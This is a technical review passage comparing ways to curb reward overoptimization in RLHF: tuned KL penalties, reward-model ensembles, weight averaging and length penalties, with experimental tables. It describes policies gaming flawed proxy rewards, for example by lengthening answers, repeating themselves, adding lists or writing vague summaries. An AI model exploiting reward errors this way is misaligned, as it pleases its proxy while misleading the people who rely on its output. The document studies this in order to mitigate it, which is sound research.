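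Keeping β fixed when the reward model changes can be misleading. Take the illustrative curve from the first section, which peaks at 7.4 nats, and suppose a baseline run ends at 36 nats with a gold reward of 0.62. If the researchers then halve every score the reward model gives, the new run ends at about 9 nats with a gold reward of 1.35. The change looks like a cure for overoptimization, although it has corrected no errors. If the baseline had ended at 4 nats with a gold reward of 1.31, the same change would have cut the KL divergence to 1 nat and the gold reward to 1.00, and it would have looked harmful.

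Rescaling each reward model to the same standard deviation on the SFT model's answers can reduce the problem but doesn't remove it, because two reward models with the same spread on ordinary answers can still differ on the unusual ones that optimization finds. Sweeping β separately for each reward model is safer.

### Sweeps on newer models

Later experiments suggest that the penalty can do more than stop a run early. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies from the Qwen 2.5 family on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preference labels and judged the results. They used a variant of GRPO, a relative of PPO that estimates a prompt's expected score by averaging the scores of several answers to it. They tried five values of β between 0.03 and 0.15 for the two smaller policies and two values for the largest. They stopped every run early based on its win rate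 during training, including the runs without a penalty.

| Policy size (parameters) | SFT model | Early stopping only | Early stopping and tuned KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The figures are win rates against reference answers. The last two columns show that the KL penalty added between 4.1 and 8.6 points, so it is more than another way to stop early. The optimizer may be one reason this differs from Gao and colleagues' result. This version of GRPO makes a single update per batch and has no limit like PPO's on the size of each change, so the KL penalty may have had a larger effect. A baseline that uses only early stopping can therefore be too weak, at least for this algorithm.

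Whether a penalty helps also depends on how easy the reward is to exploit. In the same study, Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on grade-school math problems with β = 0.05, carried over untuned from the earlier experiments. When a program checked the answers and their format, the penalty lowered the smallest policy's final accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 per cent. When a language model judged the answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 37.5 per cent and ended at 1.9 per cent without a penalty and 55.5 per cent with one. Accuracy in the smallest policy's unpenalized run peaked quite early, so early stopping would probably have narrowed the gap. Some recent training recipes, including those for the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, have dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards.

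The best KL distance may not carry over between policy sizes. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same distance. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize online posts. Their runs with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate where runs that replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied answers overoptimized at every bonus size they tried. The largest model used only a small KL distance, and they concluded that the effective budget varies with model size. The evidence for different budgets is weak, because they ran each setting once and a run that uses little KL is not necessarily at its peak, but it is still a reason to repeat the sweep for each model.

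When β is swept, closely related optimizers can reach similar reward at the same KL distance. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with a new algorithm that optimizes the same penalized objective by estimating the value of each token. Across a range of β values, the two had very similar reward at each KL distance on both summarization and dialogue, and most of the differences appeared to be noise. The reward was measured by the proxy, so the experiment can't show whether either algorithm overoptimized less.

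### Why a fixed reference may not reach the optimum

If k rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/k, moving the reference should do no better than choosing a smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on the summarization task with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They kept the SFT model as the reference in some runs, and in others periodically replaced it with the current policy (a "reference reset") and used larger KL coefficients, from 0.2 to 0.4. For the 1-billion-parameter policy, they tried six coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08 with the SFT reference, and none matched the runs with resets on a plot of gold reward against KL distance.

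| Policy | Win rate with fixed reference | Win rate with reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets were much better for three policies and made no real difference for the fourth. They also require many more gradient steps, so the comparison doesn't equalize computation. In theory, ten rounds at β = 0.3 correspond to a plain β of 0.03, the lowest value in the sweep without resets, so more rounds at the same β would have no counterpart in that sweep.

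Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the path training takes. In a run with the 1-billion-parameter policy, the gradient grew sharply after each reset and shrank once the reward stabilized. As it shrank, the proxy became more accurate on the policy's current answers. They argue that training longer in each round steers the policy towards flat regions of the reward, where small changes to an answer don't change its score abruptly and the proxy is more reliable. This evidence is correlational, and their mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens.

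Another explanation concerns optimization itself. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues define a policy's coverage cost as the expected number of answers sampled before seeing a best one, averaged over prompts. They construct a single-prompt problem where the starting model's coverage cost is at most 6. Training with basic policy gradients, which PPO and GRPO build on, then steadily raises the average reward but makes the best answer so rare that it contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and progress stalls.

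In the paper's example, the coverage requirement grows exponentially in 1/√ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the maximum reward, so cutting ε to a quarter roughly doubles the exponent. The proof uses exact gradients and holds for every strength of the KL penalty. The policy can get within ε of the maximum only if the penalty is weak, but a weak penalty doesn't pull the policy back toward the SFT model until the best answer's probability is almost zero. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model and far from the maximum reward. Resets avoid this problem because each round can use a strong penalty around a reference that keeps improving.

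Huang and colleagues assume that the reward is correct, so their theory covers how to reach a high proxy reward, not whether that reward matches quality. If the proxy is flawed, reaching the optimum more efficiently could increase overoptimization. The theory does show that penalized training would reach the exact solution if it fully converged, but that real training with a fixed reference can take impractically long to get there.

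### Heavy-tailed errors, where no coefficient is enough

The KL distance measures how much the probabilities of answers change, not how much harm the change does. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the reward model's error. They prove that under some conditions a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL distance and still be no better than the SFT model.

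The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(tx) P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but the normal distribution isn't. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score with only a small KL penalty by producing a very small share of answers that get enormous scores.

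As an invented example, suppose the chance of a score above x under the SFT model is 1/x³. A policy that raises the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 200 adds about 7.5 to its average score, at a KL distance of only 0.07 nats. If it instead raises the chance of scoring above 100,000 to one in 20,000, the gain is the same but the distance falls to about 0.001 nats. For the same gain, a high enough threshold makes the distance arbitrarily small. With a tail that shrinks like e^(−x), a gain of 5 obtained this way requires about 5 nats at either threshold.

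Kwa and colleagues extend this argument to language models under three assumptions: adding a token to a text always has the same result, the score depends only on the finished text, and the scores of the SFT model's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then for any target score and any KL distance above zero, some policy within that distance exceeds the target. If true quality is light-tailed, so that only errors produce the extreme scores, the average quality of such policies approaches a value no higher than the SFT model's. Because the argument holds at any KL distance, no value of β prevents this failure. The exact solution is also undefined, because the sum Z(x) is infinite for every β.

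Training may not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the proxy reward and the KL distance would both keep growing, which could still improve quality. They are more worried about training that caps the KL distance or adjusts β to hold it near a target. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy trained this way may gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers. A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this failure, but bounding can distort the objective when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

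Their own measurements suggest that real reward models are light-tailed. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion, and used Starling to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama answers looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. A policy that gave the highest-scoring string 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model but would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered only a minute fraction of possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them.

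Light tails don't guarantee that the penalty works, either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues observed a hump instead, so at least one condition must fail in practice, and Kwa and colleagues think it is independence. For example, quality could be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, while the reward model makes large errors only on answers whose quality is between −1 and 1. Even if the errors average zero at every level of quality, almost all the highest-scoring answers would be mediocre ones that the reward model scored far too high. Kwa and colleagues leave open two other explanations. A stronger search might find heavy tails in public reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed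 errors that the public ones don't.

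## Do reward model ensembles beat a single reward model with a tuned KL penalty?

In the published comparisons, ensembles usually beat a single reward model that has its best KL coefficient. Their advantage is often much smaller than when both methods use the same coefficient, however, and one larger reward model usually matches the ensemble. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the SFT model, whether or not the reward model is reliable on the new answers. An ensemble is meant to be more selective. Developers train several reward models and combine their scores, expecting the models to disagree about an answer that exploits a fault in only one of them.

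### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose k reward models give an answer y to a prompt x the scores r₁ to r_k. The three common rules are:

mean: R_mean = (1/k) Σ rᵢ

worst-case: R_min = the smallest of the rᵢ

uncertainty-weighted: R_UW = R_mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − R_mean)²

The last sum is the variance of the scores within the ensemble, and λ sets how heavily the rule penalizes it. An invented example with five models and λ = 0.5 shows how the rules differ.

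| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Answer that exploits the fifth model | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The exploit still has the higher mean score, because one extreme score outweighs four sensible ones. The good answer scores higher under the other two rules, which is why researchers call them conservative. Worst-case scoring has no coefficient to tune, but it uses only the lowest score in every case. Uncertainty weighting adds a coefficient, λ, whose appropriate value depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

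The conservative rules also need scores that are comparable across models. Since preference training uses only score differences, a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its training loss. If one model subtracts 10 from its score for every answer to a prompt, it always gives the lowest score, and worst-case scoring ignores the other four. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, since the constants never change its ranking of two answers to the same prompt.

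*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) combines a nominal reward with the ensemble's minimum, to gain some protection without letting the most pessimistic model alone determine the reward. It reports consistent gains over traditional training across several benchmarks, but these mean little unless we know how well the traditional baseline was tuned.

### The synthetic test by Coste and colleagues

The best-known case for ensembles is *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues. They rebuilt Gao and colleagues' synthetic experiment with public models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same 46,000 prompts with the same hyperparameters. They differed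 only in output-layer initialization and data order.

In half the experiments, Coste and colleagues also flipped 25 per cent of the preference labels at random, to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree. They ran PPO for 3,000 steps (6,000 for the largest proxy) and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence.

With best-of-n and the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30 per cent higher than the average single model's when the labels had no noise, and up to about 75 per cent higher when they did. Neither conservative rule led to overoptimization in either case, but averaging the ensemble's rewards did when the labels were noisy.

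These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where the gold score's zero is set. Win rates don't depend on it. With noisy labels, the answers chosen by the three kinds of ensemble beat the single models' answers on about 58 per cent of prompts, a modest advantage. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the win rate was much higher, at 72 per cent for the mean and 74 per cent for uncertainty weighting.

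With PPO and no KL penalty, the conservative ensembles overoptimized less than a single model but still overoptimized. A KL penalty of β = 0.01 was enough to stop this, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed β = 0.2, and at that setting its gold reward was significantly worse. At every β tested, the conservative ensembles matched or beat the single model's average final score, with the largest gap at small β.

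Coste and colleagues also checked whether disagreement between reward models rises when a policy exploits them. When PPO trained on the ensemble mean, the variance between members grew about threefold without label noise and two and a half times with it. With uncertainty weighting and noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20 per cent. This supports the basic idea behind ensembles, since a policy that exploits errors only one model makes should increase disagreement between the models.

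### How well tuned was the single model?

Comparing β = 0.01 with β = 0.2 is unfair because the single model did not do best at 0.2. In the main PPO comparison by Coste and colleagues, both the single model and the conservative ensembles did best at 0.01, with or without label noise. The single model did decline at 0.01, but a penalty strict enough to prevent the decline would have hurt its performance more. With each method at its best β, the uncertainty-weighted policy's final answers beat those of the single-model policies on 60 per cent of prompts without noise and 63 per cent with it. These win rates are the best estimate from the study of what an ensemble adds to a tuned penalty.

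The test meets some of the conditions for a fair comparison, since all methods used the same SFT model, data and policy size, and the researchers tuned the KL coefficient for each. Extra tuning of the ensemble probably mattered little. The researchers set λ to 0.5 because it worked best, but most reasonable values did nearly as well, and ensembles of four and five members scored about the same.

Other conditions were not met. The researchers list one PPO learning rate for all methods, and they chose β and λ using the same gold scores they reported. The main PPO comparison used three seeds and the others used one, although the single-model results in those others are averaged over the five ensemble members, which reduces the noise somewhat.

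The most serious problem with the comparison is that it uses final scores, which puts a single model at a disadvantage if it has passed its peak. In a longer run of 10,000 steps at β = 0.01, the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best, and the researchers conclude that ensembling removes the need for early stopping. That is convenient, but it doesn't show that an ensemble reaches a higher gold reward than a single model stopped at the right time.

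A rough calculation shows how much the stopping point could matter for best-of-n. If scores follow the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, d(α − βd), and an ensemble holds the single model's peak score without exceeding it, then at n = 12,500 the ensemble would look 75 per cent better if the single model had peaked at about n = 60, and 30 per cent better if it had peaked at about n = 125. Late stopping is a weaker explanation for the 30 per cent gain without label noise, since Coste and colleagues found overoptimization difficult to observe with best-of-n unless they added noise. If the single model's score had not yet declined much, stopping earlier could not have closed a 30 per cent gap, so much of that gain probably reflects a better reward signal.

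A developer probably could not get the same benefit by using validation data to choose the best of the five models. The model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Averaging the models protects against choosing one that overoptimizes, which the usual checks would miss.

The label noise may also have favoured the ensembles. Random flips have no pattern, so the mistakes they cause tend to differ between training runs, and averaging removes such mistakes. Human annotators also make systematic errors, such as preferring longer answers, and every member of an ensemble can learn those. In the synthetic test, the single-model PPO policies failed by giving long, repetitive answers. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one of them repeatedly called the same airport a major hub. A length penalty might have fixed much of this without extra compute,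 but the study did not include one. The uncertainty-weighted policy's answer was less repetitive, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive to the south.

### A sweep on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues ran a stricter test and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They used human preference data for two tasks, summarizing online posts (TL;DR) and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness). In a third task, they rewarded news summaries for consistency with their source.

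They also asked where an ensemble's diversity comes from. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" combines five models with different pretraining seeds. A "finetune ensemble" combines five that share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues.

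All 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out preference pairs but disagreed once a policy had optimized against one of them. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models that shared its pretraining gave the same summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The drop in score was less than half as large for models with shared pretraining, so an ensemble of such models will also miss much of the overestimate.

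For PPO, they trained a policy to rough convergence at each of five values of β on TL;DR and up to seven on Helpfulness, and used the last checkpoint of every run. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same human preferences, supplied the gold reward. Their full results allow a comparison of each method at its own best β. The table uses the mean rule for every ensemble, so that the ensembles don't also benefit from choosing among several rules.

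| Task and reward model size | Single model (best β) | Finetune ensemble (best β) | Pretrain ensemble (best β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 1.43 (0.1) | 1.50 (0.05) | 1.75 (0.05) |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 1.83 (0.05) | 2.20 (0.025) | 2.29 (0.025) |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 2.32 (0.025) | 2.56 (0.01) | 2.65 (0.01) |
| TL;DR, 220 million | −0.40 (0.1) | −0.39 (0.1) | −0.34 (0.03) |
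| TL;DR, 770 million | 1.51 (0.03) | 1.66 (0.03) | 2.04 (0.01) |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 1.73 (0.01) | 2.36 (0.01) | 2.37 (0.01) |

Both kinds of ensemble beat the tuned single model in every row, although the lead is negligible for the smallest models on TL;DR. For scale, in best-of-64 sampling on TL;DR, a difference of 0.25 in this reward corresponded to about 5 points of win rate over the SFT model.

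Tuning β matters a great deal for small reward models. With 220 million parameters on Helpfulness and β = 0.025 for both methods, the single model scored −0.35 and the pretrain ensemble 1.22, a gap of 1.57. At each method's best β the gap is 0.32, so four fifths of the original gap came from using too weak a penalty for the single model. With 770 million parameters, tuning shrinks the gap from 0.78 to 0.46. At 3 billion, it widens the gap from 0.23 to 0.33, because 0.025 was already the single model's best value while the ensemble did better with a smaller one. At β = 0.3, the three methods at this size scored within 0.01 of each other, because the penalty left the policy too little room to change for an ensemble to help.

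The ensembles usually did best at a lower β than the single model. A more reliable reward would have this effect, because the policy could safely move further from the SFT model. But averaging also shrinks the spread of the scores, which by itself lowers the best β.

In five of the six rows, the single model's best β lies inside the range the researchers tried, so its peak is reasonably well located. The exception is the 3-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, whose score was still rising as β fell to 0.01, the lowest value tried. Several ensembles also did best at the lowest β tried, so a wider sweep could have increased their lead. The researchers did not try early stopping, which the previous section showed to be partly interchangeable with a larger β.

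The gold reward model here was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a large Google language model that was not trained on that data, to judge the policies trained with 3-billion-parameter reward models. Ensembles still won more often than single models on both tasks. But the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimization, with win rates that fell as the KL distance grew, so the rewards in the table probably overstate how well every method performs.

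### Errors that all the members share

Ensembles can only detect errors on which their members differ. Suppose the score from model i is

rᵢ = V + S + eᵢ

where V is the answer's true quality, S is an error that every model makes and eᵢ is an error private to model i. Averaging the scores gives V + S plus the average of the private errors, which shrinks as the ensemble grows. The shared error remains in full. It also cancels out of the variance, because subtracting the mean from each score removes both V and S. Uncertainty weighting therefore charges nothing for an answer that fools every model equally, and taking the minimum doesn't help either.

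Adding members soon stops helping much for the same reason. Suppose the shared and private errors have equal variance and one model's total error variance is 1. Averaging five models lowers it to 0.6, and averaging any number of models can't lower it below 0.5. Once the private errors are small, the undeserved reward a policy gains from further optimization comes mostly from the shared error S.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors by comparing the policies' answers with the preference data. On Helpfulness, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers in the data contained a list. After training, roughly half of the answers contained one for the policies trained on three of the ensemble's individual members, and for the policy trained on the ensemble itself. On TL;DR, the ensemble's policy doubled both the length of its summaries and the longest stretch of text it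 copied from the post, even though preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.

On the news task, where the reward was factual consistency, policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary is less likely to contradict its source. Every ensemble member rewarded these summaries, and the ensembles gave only small gains. Pretraining the members separately made little difference here.

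The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Disagreement among the members can't reveal an error they all share, so the remedy for a known shared error is to correct it directly, for example by penalizing length.

### Five reward models or one larger one?

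Scoring with five reward models takes about five times as much memory and computation as scoring with one. A developer could use the same resources for a single larger reward model, which Gao and colleagues found to tolerate more optimization. The sweeps by Eisenstein and colleagues allow a direct comparison. Five 770-million-parameter models have 3.85 billion parameters in total, more than the single 3-billion-parameter model. Five 220-million-parameter models have 1.1 billion, more than a single 770-million-parameter model.

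| Task | Five smaller models, finetune ensemble | Five smaller models, pretrain ensemble | One larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 5 × 770 million against 3 billion | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.32 |
| TL;DR, 5 × 770 million against 3 billion | 1.66 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Helpfulness, 5 × 220 million against 770 million | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| TL;DR, 5 × 220 million against 770 million | −0.39 | −0.34 | 1.51 |

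Each figure is the method's score at its best β. The larger model beat the ensemble in seven of the eight comparisons, though by small margins on Helpfulness. The exception was the pretrain ensemble on TL;DR at the larger size, which required five pretraining runs. On TL;DR with small models, the ensembles scored far below the larger model, because the small models were too weak for the task and combining five of them did not fix that.

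The case for ensembles depends on whether a larger pretrained model is available. Coste and colleagues argue that a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained base, which is very expensive to create, whereas an ensemble needs only extra fine-tuning of a base the developer already has. That is true for a developer already using the largest model they can get. Other developers can download a larger base model for less than it costs to train five small ones from scratch.

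Ensembles also add to the gains from using a larger reward model. At 3 billion parameters, both pretrain and finetune ensembles beat the single model on both tasks, and the finetune ensemble captured about three quarters of the pretrain ensemble's gain on Helpfulness and nearly all of it on TL;DR. The finetune ensemble, which takes less compute to train, may therefore be enough when its members are large, although the evidence covers only two tasks and one size. Coste and colleagues also found gains for ensembles at every proxy size and every amount of training data they tested. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, and a modern reward model could behave differently.

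### Ensembles that cost as much as one model

Several groups have tried to keep the benefit of an ensemble without running five models. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the weights of the reward models instead of their scores. For M reward models with weights φ₁ to φ_M, the combined model has weights (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M, and scoring an answer takes the same compute as with one model. Averaging works here because all the models start from the same pretrained model and stay close enough that weights between theirs also give good models, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. The runs differ in data order, learning rate, dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) and sometimes the SFT checkpoint they start from.

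Ramé and colleagues also suggest why averaging the models' weights might beat averaging their scores. In a simplified two-layer model, a feature that a training run learns with probability p is scaled by p when the scores are averaged and by p² when the weights are. A feature learned by nine runs in ten then outweighs one learned by a single run in ten by 9 to 1 under score averaging and by 81 to 1 under weight averaging. Quirks that only a few runs learn, such as memorized wrong labels, lose most of their influence. But a feature that every run learns keeps its full strength, so a bias towards long answers that all the runs share would survive the averaging.

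The experiments used TL;DR, with preference labels from a large PaLM model that also served as the judge. Policies were trained with a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. A policy trained for 3,500 steps on the average of six reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. The baseline was strong because the single model was chosen for its accuracy on a separate set of 92,000 comparisons and its run was stopped before it collapsed.

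The KL coefficient was less carefully matched. The main experiments used 0.003 for every method with clean labels and 0.01 when a quarter of the labels were wrong. A separate comparison with clean labels ran the averaged model and the single model at 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, and the best value was lower for the averaged model. A shared 0.003 can't have been best for both, so the 79.4 per cent doesn't compare two tuned methods. Across the three values, though, the single model's gold reward collapsed in ways that the averaged model's did not. Increasing the number of models from six to ten delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak.

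The comparison with ordinary ensembles was also uneven. To limit computation, the score-averaging ensemble had two members, while the weight-averaged models combined two, six or ten. In the fair comparison, with two models each, weight averaging reached clearly higher gold rewards in reinforcement learning. This suggests that weight averaging does more than approximate an ensemble with less computation, at least on this one task.

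An ensemble takes less memory if its reward models share most of their weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small add-on for each model, often less than 1 per cent of the model's size, so five reward models can share one base. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that these add-ons came out too similar to give useful disagreement, so they added a training term that rewards the add-ons for being mathematically independent of one another. The policy then maximizes the mean score minus a penalty on the KL distance, with coefficient β₁, and a penalty on the standard deviation of the scores, with coefficient β₂.

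They argue for the second penalty because the KL term can fail on the answers that matter most. If the policy samples a poor answer that it has made less likely than it was under the SFT model, the logarithm in the KL penalty is negative, so the term becomes a small bonus. If the reward model also overrates that answer, neither term discourages it. A penalty on disagreement could discourage it, provided the add-ons disagree.

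They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy on TL;DR with a 6-billion-parameter gold model, and a 7-billion-parameter policy on a dialogue task. They report that the uncertainty penalty was pivotal in reducing overoptimization, but two details make the size of the effect hard to judge. Their KL term squares the logarithm and acts on the policy directly instead of through the reward, so a β₁ tuned for ordinary PPO does not carry over. In the dialogue task, the gold model had only 3 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for the reward model it was meant to check, although it had learned from more data. Attributing a gain to the uncertainty penalty would require runs without it (β₂ = 0) and a full sweep of β₁ under the same KL term.

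LoRA ensembles save memory, but *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* points out that training them still takes a lot of compute and that PPO must run every adapter on every answer. It proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model instead. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, the members share one network and each has its own small output layer, and the paper reports performance similar to a full ensemble's. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining missed about half of one another's overestimates. Members that share nearly all their weights may miss more, because they have fewer ways to disagree.

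## Do length-debiased reward models beat a simple length penalty?

Ensembles don't remove errors that all their members share, the most familiar of which is a bias towards long answers. Developers can correct this bias with a length penalty, which subtracts a small amount from the reward for each token, or by changing the reward model so that its scores no longer depend on length. Two studies swept the penalty's coefficient together with the KL coefficient, and the debiased reward model beat the length penalty in both. Other comparisons set the penalty's coefficient in advance, and in one of them the untuned penalty alone gave roughly three quarters of the gain of the more elaborate correction.

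### A reward that measures only length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed how much of PPO's usual gain a developer can get from length alone. They trained LLaMA 7B on three datasets. WebGPT has long answers to open questions, with human preference labels. Stack has technical questions, with labels based on users' upvotes. RLCD has dialogues in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse answers. PPO with a learned reward model raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

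They then replaced the learned reward model with a formula:

R(y) = 1 − | L(y)/T − 1 |

L(y) is the answer's length in tokens, and T is a target length, set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly T tokens earns a reward of 1, and the reward falls linearly on either side of T. With a target of 120, answers of 60 and 180 tokens both earn 0.5. The reward doesn't depend on the prompt or the answer's content.

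A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the results with the SFT model's answers on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates, with average token counts in brackets.

| Dataset | PPO, learned reward | PPO, length-only reward | Length-only reward, no KL penalty | Longest of 8 SFT answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 53% (167) | 48% (141) |
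| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 58% (248) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 51% (163) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so we can't distinguish the first two columns. A new reward model that beats the SFT model by 8 points on such a test may have learned only what a word count captures.

The judges' preference for length doesn't fully explain the result. On RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 117 tokens, more than the answers from either form of PPO, but won only 52 per cent of the time. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policy wrote much longer answers on RLCD, and its win rate fell from 64 to 51 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive padding is unlikely under the SFT model, so the penalty favours adding length through more descriptive writing. They chose their KL coefficient, 0.04, because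 it worked best for ordinary PPO.

They also measured how much of the rise in the learned reward came from length. They sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide, compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bucket, and averaged these gains, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket. If PPO had only moved answers into longer buckets, the result would be zero. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within buckets, so about 2 per cent of the gain was unrelated to length. The share was 53 per cent on Stack and 27 per cent on RLCD.

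The WebGPT figure is rough because the SFT model and the PPO policy wrote answers of such different lengths that few length buckets contained answers from both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the KL coefficient tripled to 0.12, which kept the answers closer in length. The share unrelated to length rose to 15 per cent on WebGPT and 57 per cent on Stack, but fell to 19 per cent on RLCD. Stack may look better partly because its SFT answers were already close to the maximum length, which left PPO little room to lengthen them.

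### Why a length penalty can fail

The same study tested a length penalty. The policy trained on

R′ = R + (1 − L/N) σ

where N is close to the SFT model's average length (100 tokens on WebGPT, 200 on Stack and 50 on RLCD) and σ is a moving average of the reward's standard deviation. Each token therefore costs σ/N, and a WebGPT answer 100 tokens longer than average loses a whole standard deviation. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed to raise the reward at all. On RLCD it worked and cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44 per cent of comparisons with standard PPO. Tripling the KL coefficient gave about the same win rate there, 43 per cent, without shortening the answers.

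Singhal and colleagues take these failures as further evidence that PPO depends on length. The coefficient may also have been wrong. Suppose a reward model's score is the answer's true quality q plus a fixed bonus a for every token:

r = q + aL

Suppose a reward model scores a response as q + aL, where q is its quality, L is its length, and a is the model's length bias. Subtracting a penalty αL leaves q + (a − α)L. If α equals a, only the quality remains. If α is too small, the policy still gains by writing more. If α is too large, the policy gains by writing less, and that gain can outweigh differences in quality.

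If quality and length are unrelated, a is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores against the lengths:

a = ρ σ / σ_L

Here ρ is the correlation between score and length, and σ_L is the standard deviation of the lengths. On WebGPT, ρ averaged 0.72 among eight answers to the same prompt. If those lengths had a standard deviation of 30 tokens, the right penalty would be 0.024σ per token, more than twice the study's σ/100. With a standard deviation of 150 tokens, it would be 0.0048σ, less than half the study's value. The study's formula includes neither ρ nor σ_L, so it gives the right coefficient only by chance. Singhal and colleagues tried other values of N, and penalties that apply only above a threshold, with similar results. They add that stricter versions generally made convergence harder, as we would expect if the coefficient was already too large.

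In this simple model, if the length bias adds the same bonus for every token, the right α removes it completely, and the only advantage of a debiased reward model is that the developer doesn't have to search for α. The debiased model can do better if the per-token bonus changes with length or differs between prompts. It can also do better if, without length as a shortcut, it learns more about quality from the same data.

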